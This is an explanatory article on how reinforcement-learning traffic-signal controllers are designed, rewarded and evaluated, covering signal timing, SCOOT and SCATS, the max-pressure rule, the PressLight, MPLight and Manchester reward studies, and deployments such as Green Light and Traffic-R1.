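# Reinforcement learning for traffic signals: what the controllers optimise, what they leave out and how cities check them

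## How traffic signals are timed and how a controller can learn

Traffic signals divide the time at a junction among streams of vehicles and pedestrians whose paths cross. Engineers can work out that division in advance, or a computer can revise it every few seconds using data from traffic sensors. Signals that are revised this way are called adaptive, and cities have used them since the 1970s. Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The program learns a rule for changing the lights this way, without an engineer having to write it.

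Whichever method a city uses, the computer optimises a number its sensors can supply, most often vehicle delay or queue length. Pedestrians, ambulance crews and residents of side streets also care about other things. How well the number reflects those depends on details of signal timing that few road users notice.

### One junction through one cycle

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) tests a learning controller at a simulated junction where a main street running east and west meets a smaller street running north and south. In each direction, the main street has two lanes for traffic going straight on and one for left turns, while the cross street has one of each. Traffic keeps to the right, so a left turn cuts across oncoming vehicles. The layout is ordinary enough to show how older kinds of controller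 work too.

The signal serves traffic in phases, which are sets of non-conflicting movements that get green together. (British engineers say "stage", and American manuals often use "phase" for a single movement's green.) A simple sequence has four phases: the two left turns off the main street, the two straight-on movements along it, and then the same two pairs for the cross street. One full round is a cycle, and each phase's share of it is called a split. A 100-second cycle might have splits of 15, 43, 12 and 30 seconds.

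Each green has a minimum length, because drivers who meet an unexpectedly short one may brake hard and get hit from behind. The US Federal Highway Administration's 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced, lists typical minimums of 7 to 15 seconds for traffic going straight on a major road with a limit of 40 mph or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn.

The yellow that follows must last long enough for a driver either to stop or to reach the junction. On a flat road the usual formula is t + v/(2a), where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed and a the rate of braking. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 10 feet per second squared, traffic at 30 mph (44 feet per second) needs 3.2 seconds of yellow. A red clearance interval, commonly known as all-red, then gives the last vehicle time to clear the junction before the next phase starts. A 20-foot car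 crossing 70 feet of junction at the same speed needs another 2 seconds.

Each change of phase uses up about 5 seconds, so four changes take roughly 20 seconds of a 100-second cycle. The same changes would take a third of a 60-second cycle. Longer cycles therefore carry more traffic, but anyone who has just missed a green waits through a longer red.

Pedestrians have their own intervals. The walk signal typically shows for 7 seconds, followed by a clearance time equal to the width of the road divided by walking speed. For a main street 60 feet (18 metres) wide, FHWA gives a clearance of 15 seconds at a walking speed of 4 feet per second, 17 seconds at 3.5 and 20 seconds at 3. People cross the main street while the cross street has green, so at 3.5 feet per second that green has to last 24 seconds, or about 30 with yellow and red clearance. The 30-second split in the example is based on walking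 speed, regardless of how many cars are waiting. Many signals have a push button and run these intervals only after someone presses it. Under the alternative setting, pedestrian recall, the walk signal appears every cycle.

Engineers also set an offset, which is the lag between the greens of adjacent signals. If the next signal east is 1,500 feet away and traffic moves at 35 mph, a group of cars arrives there after 29 seconds, and an offset of 29 seconds lets it pass without stopping. The same offset may work badly for westbound traffic, so engineers often favour the inbound direction in the morning and the outbound one in the evening. The two signals also need the same cycle length, or one exactly half the other, because otherwise the offset changes from one cycle to the next.

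### Preset plans and simple detectors

A signal under fixed-time control repeats a preset plan regardless of traffic. Most cities that use this method keep several plans and switch between them at set times. It needs no detectors, so detector faults can't affect it, and it suits a dense downtown grid where traffic is much the same every weekday. However, the plans go out of date. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet from DETR, then the British transport ministry, puts the rate at about 3 percent a year and cites an estimate that updating Toronto's plans would take 30 person-years of work.

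Actuated control adds detectors, usually wire loops in the road surface, and a few rules. Suppose the main street has green late at night and a car pulls up on the cross street. The loop under the car sends the controller a request for green, known as a call. The main street keeps its green until the gap between its passing cars exceeds a set time of a few seconds, or until the green reaches a set maximum. The cross street then gets its minimum green, and each further car over the loop extends it a little. If nobody is waiting to turn left, the controller skips the left-turn phase.

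FHWA considers this the best form of control for an isolated junction when every movement has detectors. But the rules are crude because they depend on whether anyone is waiting on red, not how many. A steady trickle of cars can therefore keep a signal green until it reaches its maximum green time, even while a long queue waits on red. A failed loop detector normally places a continuous call, so one fault can extend a phase to its maximum in every cycle.

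### SCOOT and SCATS

Adaptive control recomputes the signal timing from measured traffic. National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* defines it as an advanced system that does not run on time-of-day plans. Two such systems dominate the history of the field, and their classic versions are not based on learning.

A British government laboratory began work on SCOOT, the Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, in 1973. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) sets out the method. The detectors sit as far upstream as possible, ideally just past the previous junction, so that a car crosses one as it enters the street. The computer records how the flow over each detector varies through the signal cycle. It then adds the usual driving time to the stop line and checks what the signal will show when the cars arrive. Cars due during red are added to an estimated queue, which drains at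 a set rate once the light turns green. This estimate can include cars that have parked before reaching the stop line. A detector that stays covered provides a partial check, because it shows that the real queue has reached back to the start of the street.

The computer uses these estimates to make three kinds of small adjustment. A few seconds before each change of phase, it compares changing early, on schedule or late, in steps of 1 to 4 seconds according to DETR. It picks the option that most relieves the approach with the highest degree of saturation, which is the flow as a share of the most that the green could let through. Part of each adjustment carries over into the stored plan, so a lasting shift in traffic moves the splits a long way over several minutes. The computer adjusts the offset by testing once per cycle whether moving the whole junction's timing 4 seconds earlier or later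 would shorten the queues on the adjoining streets. Every five minutes, or every two and a half when demand is rising fast, it lengthens or shortens the cycle of a whole group of signals by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, aiming to keep the busiest junction about 90 percent saturated.

In a network of 50 junctions with three phases each and a 90-second cycle, the controller makes some 6,000 split decisions an hour, and Hunt and colleagues found that two thirds of them changed nothing. They kept the steps small because earlier systems, which switched whole plans, disrupted traffic for two or more cycles at each switch. A new plan then had to stay in force for ten minutes or more to make up for the disruption, so traffic had to be forecast over that time. Small steps need no such forecast, and they also limit the harm a faulty detector can do before the system identifies it.

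These step sizes apply to the classic system. TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History* lists larger split changes in version 7 and a walk signal whose length depends on the number of pedestrians. TRL Software has added forecasts of traffic up to 30 minutes ahead in SCOOT 8 AI. Predicting traffic is different from learning which phase to show, and a product with "AI" in its name may do either.

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, dates from 1974, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. Its main detectors are at the stop line, where they measure the degree of saturation, or how fully traffic used the green that just ended. If cars cross in a dense stream for 27 seconds of a 30-second green, the degree of saturation is about 90 percent. According to the vendor's description, which National Academies Press published around 2009, signals work in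 groups of up to about ten, each with one critical junction. A regional computer adjusts the group's cycle length to hold the busiest lane near a target, typically 90 percent. It changes the splits at the critical junction slightly each cycle so that competing approaches end up equally saturated, and it selects offsets from a prepared set to suit the links with the heaviest flow. The controller in the roadside cabinet can still end a green early or skip an empty phase. It also times the minimum green, yellow, red clearance and pedestrian clearance, which the regional computer cannot shorten.

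SCOOT uses a model of traffic to estimate a queue before it forms, while SCATS has no such model and corrects the timing afterwards. A comparison of ten adaptive systems, published by National Academies Press around 2009, reported no hard evidence that systems that anticipate queues work better on the street. A model lets the computer act sooner, but its errors carry forward from one street to the next.

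### Learning the rule

In both systems, engineers decided what to compare, how large a step to take and what target to aim for. With reinforcement learning, the program learns its control rule through training, after an engineer specifies what it can read, what it can do and how to score the outcome.

At the junction described above, Kwesiga and colleagues defined the program's state as the number of vehicles in each approach lane and the seconds of green each movement has had so far. With ten lanes and eight movements, the state has eighteen numbers. The action is the choice of the next phase from eight possible pairs of movements, such as both left turns off the main street, or a left turn together with the straight-on traffic beside it. Other designs fix the order of phases, and the action is the length of the next green. Before each choice, the software blocks every option that would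 break a minimum green or a clearance interval, so the program doesn't have to learn those rules and cannot break them to reduce delay. The reward is the negative of the total delay to all vehicles on the approaches, where delay is the extra travel time caused by stopping or slowing.

The policy is the rule that maps state to action, here a neural network that turns the eighteen numbers into a probability for each phase. A second network, the critic, estimates V(s), the total future reward to expect from state s. Suppose an action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′. The program then computes

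r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. A positive result means that the action turned out better than the critic's estimate, and training raises its probability in similar states; a negative result lowers it. The training method, proximal policy optimization, gives no credit for moving a probability more than 20 percent from its old value in one update, so a single lucky run of traffic cannot overturn the policy. The term for future reward matters a good deal at a signal. A change of phase costs about five seconds at once and pays off only later, as the other queue drains.

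An untrained policy picks phases almost at random, which no city would accept on a real street, so training takes place in a simulator. Kwesiga and colleagues used SUMO, an open-source program that simulates each vehicle individually, including how it follows the one in front. CityFlow, another common choice, is less detailed but runs faster on large networks. At each decision point, the learning program reads the vehicle counts from SUMO and sends back a phase, and the simulation then runs until the next decision. Each training episode covers an hour of traffic. Performance levelled off within about 500 episodes for a policy trained on a single pattern of demand, and after about 1,250 for one trained on three patterns. The team trained both for 5,000 episodes, equivalent to nearly seven months of continuous traffic.

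They then compared the two policies with actuated control, whose settings they had optimised separately for each test. This is a harder test than comparing against a fixed-time plan, as many studies do. On a demand pattern familiar from training, both policies cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement. On a very different pattern, the more narrowly trained policy did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic. The more broadly trained policy still did better than actuated control for most movements, including the busy ones, but delay rose slightly on two left turns that carried only 60 vehicles an hour each.

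All of this took place in a SUMO simulation of an imaginary junction, with default driver behaviour and accurate vehicle counts. The team kept demand between 50% and just over 100% of the junction's capacity, because the choice of controller makes little difference outside that range. Minimum green times determine most of the timing in light traffic. When traffic is heavy, every phase runs to its maximum, so any controller behaves much like a fixed-time one.

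### Aims, sensors and the number between them

The two quiet left turns lost time because the reward is a sum over vehicles. Few vehicles turn there, so their waiting adds little to the total, and a policy can score well while making them wait a bit longer. The training worked as intended, but the city has to decide whether the outcome is acceptable, because the reward doesn't measure that.

A city wants a junction where people on foot don't wait so long that they step out against the light, ambulances get through, no neighbourhood bears all the waiting, and nobody gets hurt. The sensors measure much less than that. A loop detects a vehicle above it, so it counts a full bus as one vehicle. A push button registers that someone pressed it, but not how many people are waiting. The computer optimises a number calculated from these readings. In SCOOT's original form, that number is the sum of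 the estimated queues, with optional weights for stops and congestion, and it would reach zero if every vehicle met a green light. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the city's aims.

Learned policies, adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, and tools that only advise engineers can all optimise much the same proxy. TRANSYT, a British program that calculates fixed-time plans from average flows, is an advisory tool because its plans take effect only after an engineer loads them. Anything the proxy omits has to be handled another way, mostly through limits that the optimiser may not cross, such as the minimum green, the clearance intervals and the time needed to walk 60 feet. Those limits guarantee that a person who has started to cross can finish, but they don't account for how long that person waited for the walk signal.

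## The rewards used to train signal controllers

Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controller to reduce total vehicle delay. Other researchers have used queue length, the time cars spend stopped, average speed, the number of vehicles that get through, or the difference in crowding between one road and the next. All of these are proxies for quick journeys. Most of them lead to similar signals in light traffic, but in heavy traffic they can result in different streets getting the green light. Controllers also learn far better from some rewards than from others, even when the rewards express the same aim.

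Many studies judge the finished controller by average travel time, but travel time is hard to use as a training reward because it is known only when a trip ends. If a trip takes five minutes and passes six signals, each making a decision every ten seconds, the signals make 180 decisions before the car arrives, and the total trip time doesn't show which of them helped. Wei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, give this as the reason researchers score each action on something they can measure straight afterwards. Many designs add several such measures together, and they also warn that a small change in the weights can alter the results dramatically. A travel-time reward would also need sensors that recognise the same vehicle at both ends of its trip, which a wire loop can't do.

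### Seven rewards for vehicles

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) defines the first six rewards below for a junction with camera-based sensors. It omits pressure because that reward needs data from neighbouring roads. In the formulas, q is the number of vehicles queueing in a lane, τ is the time a vehicle has waited, s is its speed, s_max is the highest speed allowed, and δ is the length of one simulation step. Σ means a sum over lanes, or over vehicles and time steps.

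| Reward | Score after each action | What the sensors have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −Σ q | Stopped vehicles in each lane, which loops can estimate |
| Waiting time | −Σ τ | How long each vehicle has stood still, from a sensor that can tell vehicles apart |
| Delay | −D, where D = Σ δ(1 − s/s_max) since the last action | The speed of every approaching vehicle, moment by moment |
| Change in delay | D for the previous interval minus D for this one | The same as for delay |
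| Throughput | Vehicles that have crossed since the last action | A count at the stop line |
| Average speed | The mean of s/s_max | The speed of every vehicle near the junction |
| Pressure | Minus the difference between traffic on the roads in and traffic on the roads out | Counts on both sides of the junction |

Queue length, waiting time and delay overlap a good deal. Ten cars that queue for one second wait ten seconds in total, so adding up the queue length every second gives the total time that cars have stood still. Delay also includes time lost to slow driving. A car moving at 10 mph on a 30 mph street loses two thirds of a second every second, which queue length and waiting time leave out.

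The waiting-time reward depends on when the clock starts. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues measure waiting since the last action, so that every standing car adds about the same amount. If the clock starts when a car stops, long waits count for much more, because a wait of T seconds, summed second by second, adds T²/2 to the penalty. One wait of 90 seconds then adds as much as a hundred waits of 9 seconds, although the hundred short waits total ten times as much lost time.

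Change in delay gives the controller credit for improvement. If the delays in successive intervals are D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂. With a discount factor γ, their sum works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

which is a constant plus the ordinary delay reward, shrunk by a factor of 1 − γ. On paper, then, the two rewards rank every policy in the same order. In practice one of them trains much worse, as the Manchester results below show.

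### Two queues and one green

Suppose approach A has ten cars that have waited 12 seconds each, with nine more cars on the road ahead. Approach B has four cars that have waited 90 seconds each, and the road ahead is empty. Only one approach can have the green.

Suppose a signal must choose between approach A, with ten queued cars and nine on the road beyond, and approach B, with four queued cars and an empty road beyond. The cars at A have waited a total of 120 seconds since stopping, and those at B 360 seconds. A rule that serves the longest queue picks A, while a rule based on total waiting time picks B. A pressure rule, which subtracts the number of cars on the road beyond from the number queued, also picks B, because the pressure is 4 − 0 = 4 at B and 10 − 9 = 1 at A. The waiting-time and pressure rules agree here for unrelated reasons. If the road beyond A emptied, A's pressure would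 rise to ten and the pressure rule would switch to A, but the waiting-time rule would still pick B.

A reward based on delay leads to the same choice as one based on queue length. Each stopped car adds one second of delay every second, however long it has already waited, so ten stopped cars add more delay than four. A reward based on throughput slightly favours A. If cars leave at one every two seconds, a ten-second green clears five cars from A and four from B, provided the road beyond A has room.

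A trained controller looks further ahead than these rules do. Even with a queue-length reward, it might serve B first, because B's four cars clear in about eight seconds, and then give A a long green. Training searches for the sequence of greens that scores best under the chosen reward.

### One training update

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used a deep Q-network, which is a common alternative to the method Kwesiga and colleagues used and has no separate critic. A single neural network takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each possible action. The Q-value estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the controller takes that action now and the best available action every time after that.

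The controller chose between two phases, green for the main road or green for the side roads. The state recorded how occupied each lane was and which phase was showing over the previous 12 seconds. Once a phase had passed its minimum green, the controller could extend it by 0.6 seconds or start changing to the other one.

Take a queue-length reward and the study's discount factor of 0.8. In some state the network gives −44 for extending the green and −42 for changing it. The less negative number wins, so the controller changes phase. (During training it sometimes picks at random instead, to find out about actions it would otherwise neglect.) The simulation runs until the next decision, when nine cars are queueing, so the reward is −9. In this new state the best available action has a Q-value of −35. The program now computes a target for the earlier estimate:

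−9 + 0.8 × (−35) = −37

The network had predicted −42, so the change of phase turned out 5 points better than expected. In the simplest form of Q-learning, which stores its values in a table, the program would move the old value part of the way towards the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value would be −41.5. A deep Q-network has no table, so the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to shrink the error. This also shifts the estimates for similar states.

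Two additions keep training stable. The program stores each experience (state, action, reward and next state) in memory and trains on random batches of these experiences, because successive moments at a junction are too alike to learn from in order. It also takes the −35 from an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only after a set number of episodes, because otherwise each update would shift the target for the next one.

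### Rewards compared at a junction in Greater Manchester

Published results for different rewards are hard to compare because the studies also differ in their junctions, traffic and learning methods. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues changed only the reward. They modelled a real four-way junction in Greater Manchester in SUMO and calibrated the model with three and a half months of data from cameras there. They trained ten controllers on each reward, kept the best one, and measured the average time vehicles stood still. The table gives some of their results, in seconds, for flows of 1,714, 2,117 and 2,400 vehicles an hour. The highest flow is slightly more than the junction can serve.

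| Reward or rule | Light | Busy | Overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in delay | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first, no learning | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Actuated control | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Rewarding average speed worked best, and multiplying it by an estimate of current demand improved the result slightly, to 14.3 seconds in the overloaded case. But the gaps among the top three rewards are small. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, chosen on the same test, so a difference of about a second may be due to luck in training.

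The results lower in the table are less likely to be due to chance. Controllers trained to reduce waiting time did badly even on waiting time when traffic was heavy. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest this is because a queue or a speed describes the junction at one moment, as the state does, while waiting time depends partly on what happened before. That can't be the whole explanation, because delay also builds up over an interval, and the delay reward came close to the best score in the overloaded case. They also point out that a waiting-time reward ignores cars creeping forward in congestion.

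Controllers trained on change in delay did much worse than those trained on delay, although the algebra above shows that both rewards have the same best policy. The difference must come from how well the network learns from each reward, so a reward with the right best policy can still produce a poor controller. Seven earlier studies had used a reward based on change in delay.

Rewarding throughput failed at every level of traffic, and a study of a junction in Kuwait found much the same. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) used a reward that combined a bonus for each vehicle that crossed with penalties for queues and waiting. The controller chose the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds. With the full reward, vehicles stood still for 27.8 seconds on average. This rose to 30.7 seconds without the waiting penalty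 and 32.7 seconds without the queue penalty. When the reward included only throughput, the average was 76.6 seconds, compared with 49.1 seconds under a fixed-time plan.

One reason is that throughput barely varies. Over a simulated day, about 36,225 vehicles crossed the Kuwait junction under each of three controllers, with totals differing by no more than five. As long as a signal can cope with demand, every vehicle that arrives eventually leaves, so the count is the same however long they waited. Another likely reason, which neither paper tests, is that both rewards count vehicles per action and the actions differ in length, so a controller can raise its score per action by choosing the longest one. In Kuwait a 60-second green lets more cars through than a 15-second one, and in Manchester a change of phase lasts longer than a 0.6-second extension.

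In light traffic, the simplest rule, serving the longest queue, gave an average wait of 6.3 seconds, about the same as the best learned controllers. In heavy traffic it does worse than they do because it changes phase too often. Moving vehicles spread out, so the queue at the red light soon looks longer than the stream passing through the green, and each change wastes several seconds. The simulation behind all these results had no pedestrians, but a later comparison of 30 rewards includes them.

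### The max-pressure rule

Pressure was a rule for choosing the next phase several years before anyone used it as a reward for traffic signals. Levin (2023), in *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, traces the idea to a 1990 method for sending packets through communication networks. Pravin Varaiya published an influential version for traffic signals in 2013. For each movement from road i to road j, the controller computes

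w(i,j) = x(i,j) − Σ p(j,k) · x(j,k)

Here x(i,j) is the number of vehicles on road i that will continue to road j, x(j,k) is the number on road j that will continue to road k, and p(j,k) is the share of road j's traffic that normally goes to road k. The counts include vehicles still driving towards the queue. Suppose 12 vehicles are heading for a road where 10 vehicles will go straight on at the next junction and 5 will turn left. If 80 percent of that road's traffic normally goes straight on and 20 percent turns left, the pressure is 12 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 3. The controller multiplies each movement's pressure by the rate at which vehicles can leave on green, adds up the results for each phase, and gives green to the phase with the largest total.

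Under Varaiya's theorem, max pressure keeps a network stable at any demand for which some way of timing the signals can. Stable here means that the average number of vehicles in the network stays below some fixed limit however long the signals run. Each junction needs counts only from the roads that meet there, and nobody has to know the demand in advance. For example, if two conflicting streams share a capacity of 1,800 vehicles an hour, max pressure keeps the queues bounded when 1,700 arrive each hour. No controller can do so when 1,900 arrive, so the theorem doesn't apply at that demand.

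The proof uses the sum of the squared vehicle counts. Squaring makes one long queue add more to the sum than several short ones with the same total, so moving vehicles from a crowded road to an emptier one lowers the sum. When demand is within capacity, the expected change in the sum in one step is at most K − ε|x|, where |x| is the number of vehicles in the network and K and ε are positive constants. When |x| is larger than K/ε, the sum falls on average, so the queues tend to shrink.

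All this assumes a simplified network in which roads can hold any number of vehicles, changing phase takes no time, average demand and turning shares stay constant, and drivers keep to their routes. None of these assumptions holds in a city. A full road can stop vehicles from moving even on a green light, and a rule that ignores the time lost in switching may switch too often. *Learning the max pressure control for urban traffic networks* (2022) deals with the lost time by using reinforcement learning to tune a modified rule. It proves that the modified rule also serves all demand within capacity, but again in a simplified queueing model. According to Levin, other researchers have extended the guarantee to roads with limited space and to signals with a fixed cycle, but as of 2023 nobody had proved it for the most realistic models of how drivers follow one another.

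Even where the theorem holds, delays can be long, because a bounded queue can still be a long one. A fixed-time plan with the right splits would also keep queues bounded if engineers knew the demand exactly. The basic rule also doesn't limit how long one movement can wait, so a quiet side street can stay on red for a very long time. Levin lists 17 comparisons in realistic simulations, of which 14 found some improvement from max pressure. Eight of the 17 compared it only with fixed-time signals.

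### PressLight and MPLight

Max pressure is a greedy rule, since it picks the phase with the best numbers now and takes no account of what follows. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, trained a deep Q-network on pressure so that it could plan further ahead. Their reward compares how full each entering lane l is with how full the exit lane m is:

r = −Σ |x(l)/x_max(l) − x(m)/x_max(m)|

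where x_max is the most vehicles a lane can hold. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so an exit lane fuller than the entering lane costs as much as the reverse. The best possible score is zero. An empty junction earns it, and so does a junction where every lane is equally jammed.

Wei and colleagues argue that the stability guarantee in Varaiya's theorem also applies to PressLight's reward. Their proof starts from the theorem and replaces vehicle counts with densities. But the theorem covers a controller that chooses the phase with the highest pressure at every step, and a trained network may not do that. The evidence for PressLight therefore has to come from its simulations.

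The most useful of these kept the controller's inputs the same and changed only the reward, from a weighted mix of measures to pressure. On a simulated main road with six junctions and heavy traffic, average travel time fell from 200 to 160 seconds when demand was fairly steady, and from 196 to 185 seconds when it had a peak. In a simpler test, all traffic on the main road went one way at a constant rate, so the best plan was already known, and PressLight matched it. With 300-metre blocks and cars travelling at 10 metres per second, its signals settled on an offset of about 30 seconds without being programmed to use one.

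*Toward A Thousand Lights* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to 2,510 simulated signals in Manhattan with a controller called MPLight. Its simpler reward is minus the absolute difference between the total queue on the entering lanes and the total queue on the exit lanes. Unlike PressLight's reward, this lets imbalances cancel out. If one movement has five more cars waiting than its exit lane holds and another has five fewer, MPLight's penalty is zero.

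All 2,510 signals share one network because training a separate network for each would be slow. The network takes as input a signal's current phase and the pressure on its movements, and it is trained on data from all of them. Adding pressure to three existing learning designs cut travel time in Manhattan by about 8 percent in two cases and 1 percent in the third.

### What the comparisons prove

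MPLight reduced average travel time in Manhattan by 51 percent compared with fixed-time control, from 974 to 473 seconds, but by only 5 percent compared with max pressure, which needs no training. Such differences between baselines are common. In the Kuwait study, the learned controller cut standing time by 46 percent against a fixed-time plan but by 34 percent against a simple responsive rule. Even that rule was a fairly weak baseline, because it set the length of each green in proportion to the queue and, unlike ordinary actuated control, did not end the green when a gap appeared in the traffic.

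When demand varies, almost any controller with working detectors has an advantage over a fixed-time plan, and a poor plan makes that advantage larger. In the PressLight tests, the fixed-time plan gave every phase 15 seconds and set the offsets at random, even where the main road carried more than three times as much traffic as the side streets. No competent engineer would time a street that way, so a city's own plan is a fairer baseline. US DOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarises a test on 12 simulated signals along Sheppard Avenue, where a learned controller cut the total time vehicles spent in the network from about 2,303 hours to 1,878, a reduction of roughly 19 percent.

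How well a controller appears to perform depends on the metric as well as on the controller it is compared with. In the 30-minute Manhattan simulations, max pressure had the second-best average travel time, at 498 seconds, but only 2,143 vehicles finished their trips. A learned controller averaged 513 seconds, and 6,346 vehicles finished. About 25,000 vehicles an hour were entering the network, so under every controller a large share were still in it when the simulation ended. Average travel time means little under those conditions because it depends on when the researchers stop the simulation. If 100 more vehicles arrive each hour than can leave, the queue grows by 100 vehicles every hour, and delays grow with it.

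In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) first measure how much traffic each controller can handle. They vary the demand on the main road and the side roads, and record every combination at which the queues stay stable. They call this set the capacity region, and argue that travel times are worth comparing only at demands inside every tested controller's region.

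One study compared max pressure with three learned designs on a simulated corridor with three junctions, using negative queue length as the reward for all three designs. The first used a single controller for all three signals, the second gave each signal its own policy, and the third gave every signal a copy of the same policy. All three learned designs stayed stable over a substantially larger range of demand than max pressure, although they were trained at only one level of demand, 700 vehicles an hour in each direction. Within the range that all the learned designs could handle, the single controller had the shortest travel times, and those of the separate policies were only slightly longer. The shared policy did worse as main-road traffic grew, because the middle junction and the outer ones have different roles.

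The shared policy can be used on a new street without retraining. Song and colleagues copied it to a row of 13 signals with all the main-road traffic going one way. At the best spacing, 700 metres, about 57 percent of those vehicles drove the whole length without stopping. About 93 percent passed a single isolated signal without stopping, so if stops at the 13 signals were independent, only 0.93¹³, or 39 percent, would have driven the whole length without a stop. Some coordination had evidently emerged, although the signals exchanged no information. The corridor was very simple, with one lane in each direction and no turning traffic, and the signals could change only every 17 seconds.

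Max pressure is a strong baseline in theory, but most junctions with detectors run actuated control, and few studies tune it as carefully as Kwesiga and colleagues did. Their gain of 11 to 32 percent is therefore more informative than many larger published figures. Straight-on traffic gained 11 to 14 percent on the main street and about 30 percent on the cross street. Even when demand differed only mildly from a pattern used in training, both policies did worse than actuated control for westbound traffic going straight on, though they did better for most other movements. None of these learned controllers was compared with SCOOT or SCATS, so the results do not show how much learning would add in a city that already has adaptive signals.

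## Where adaptive and learned control runs on real streets

Nearly all the learned controllers described so far have run only in simulation. Cities and companies report deploying "AI traffic lights" on real streets, but many of these systems involve no reinforcement learning. Some change the lights themselves, while others only send suggestions to engineers.

### Four degrees of authority

These systems differ in what the software can do without a person's approval. Some software only proposes new timings, and an engineer decides whether to load them. Other software, such as SCOOT and SCATS, adjusts the plan automatically. A scheduling system goes further and uses predicted vehicle arrivals to calculate when each green should start and end. A learned policy can request the next phase directly.

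Scheduling software and a learned policy have about the same power over the lights, but engineers wrote the scheduling method, while the policy came from training. In the table, "not stated" means the published descriptions mention AI or machine learning but don't specify whether it includes reinforcement learning.

| System | Where it has run | What the software does | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
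| Green Light | About 20 cities | Advises engineers | Not stated |
| Traffic-R1 | 10 junctions in an unnamed Chinese city | Drafts daily plans for approval, and changes signals live during incidents under supervision | Yes |
| SCOOT and SCATS | Cities worldwide | Adjusts plans | No |
| Chaoyang district | 62 junctions in Beijing | Adjusts plans | Not stated |
| Haidian district | 19 junctions in Beijing | Adjusts plans | Not stated |
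| NREL field test | 4 junctions in Chattanooga, for four days | Adjusts splits | No |
| Surtrac | Pittsburgh | Schedules greens | No |
| DALI | 3 junctions in Richardson, Texas | Schedules greens | Only to tune three thresholds |
| VivaCity | Greater Manchester, Cambridge and Peterborough | Requests phases | Yes |

### Green Light's suggestions

Google launched Green Light in 2023. According to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), the tool uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how a signal runs, including its cycle, the waits it causes and its coordination with nearby signals. It then recommends a change, such as moving some green time from one approach to another. City engineers review the recommendation, alter it if they wish and load it through their own system. Google later measures whether vehicles stop less often.

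This approach needs no new detectors, and engineers can load a change in as little as five minutes, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Google says early numbers show the potential to cut stops by up to 30 percent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 percent, which are upper limits rather than averages.

By May 2025, Boston's engineers had used Green Light's recommendations to retime the signals at 114 junctions. The city evaluated the second phase of the programme with INRIX, a traffic data company. Delay fell by an average of 13.5 percent and unnecessary stops by 20 percent at the newly retimed junctions, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. The best result was at Beacham Street and Maffa Way, where delay fell by 24 percent.

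The announcement doesn't mention a comparison with junctions that kept their old timing. Green Light is used to find junctions with a problem, and an outdated plan is likely to improve no matter who revises it. Boston's engineers also carried out 81 conventional retimings in the same fiscal year. Comparing those with the Green Light changes would show how much Google's advice adds to ordinary maintenance, but the city gives no results for the conventional retimings.

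Vancouver's pilot of Google's Green Light began on July 17, 2026 and runs until the end of 2027. Google has no connection to the city's signals, and the city doesn't share its timing plans, so Green Light infers the existing timing from how vehicles move. The service is free, and the city can leave with 60 days' notice.

### Traffic-R1

Traffic-R1 is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with three billion parameters. It reads a written description of the traffic at a junction, writes out its reasoning and chooses a signal phase. Zou, Yang and colleagues (*Traffic-R1*, 2025) trained it by reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model received a reward when its choice matched the one human experts approved, across about 3,000 traffic scenes. In the second, it controlled a simulated grid of 16 junctions, with a reward based on queue length and waiting time.

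The deployment section of the Traffic-R1 paper describes a narrower role for the model than the abstract, which says it manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day. The model works on ten junctions in a central business district, 600 to 800 metres apart. A separate program forecasts the next day's traffic from the previous 30 days, and Traffic-R1 uses the forecast to draft a timing plan. The plan takes effect only after experts at the traffic authority review and approve it. The model can change signals live only in response to incidents, under an expert's supervision. Zou and colleagues say that safety rules and regulations make full, direct control by the model infeasible.

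In a six-week test, the system alternated weekly with manual control by human operators. On weekday evenings between 4 pm and 7:30 pm, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9.3 percent) and the maximum from 50.3 to 48.1 (4.4 percent), though the paper gives no unit for these figures. Daily staff time fell by about 75 percent, from over two hours to a little over half an hour. The abstract gives more cautious figures for the same deployment, with queues more than 5 percent shorter and workload halved, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

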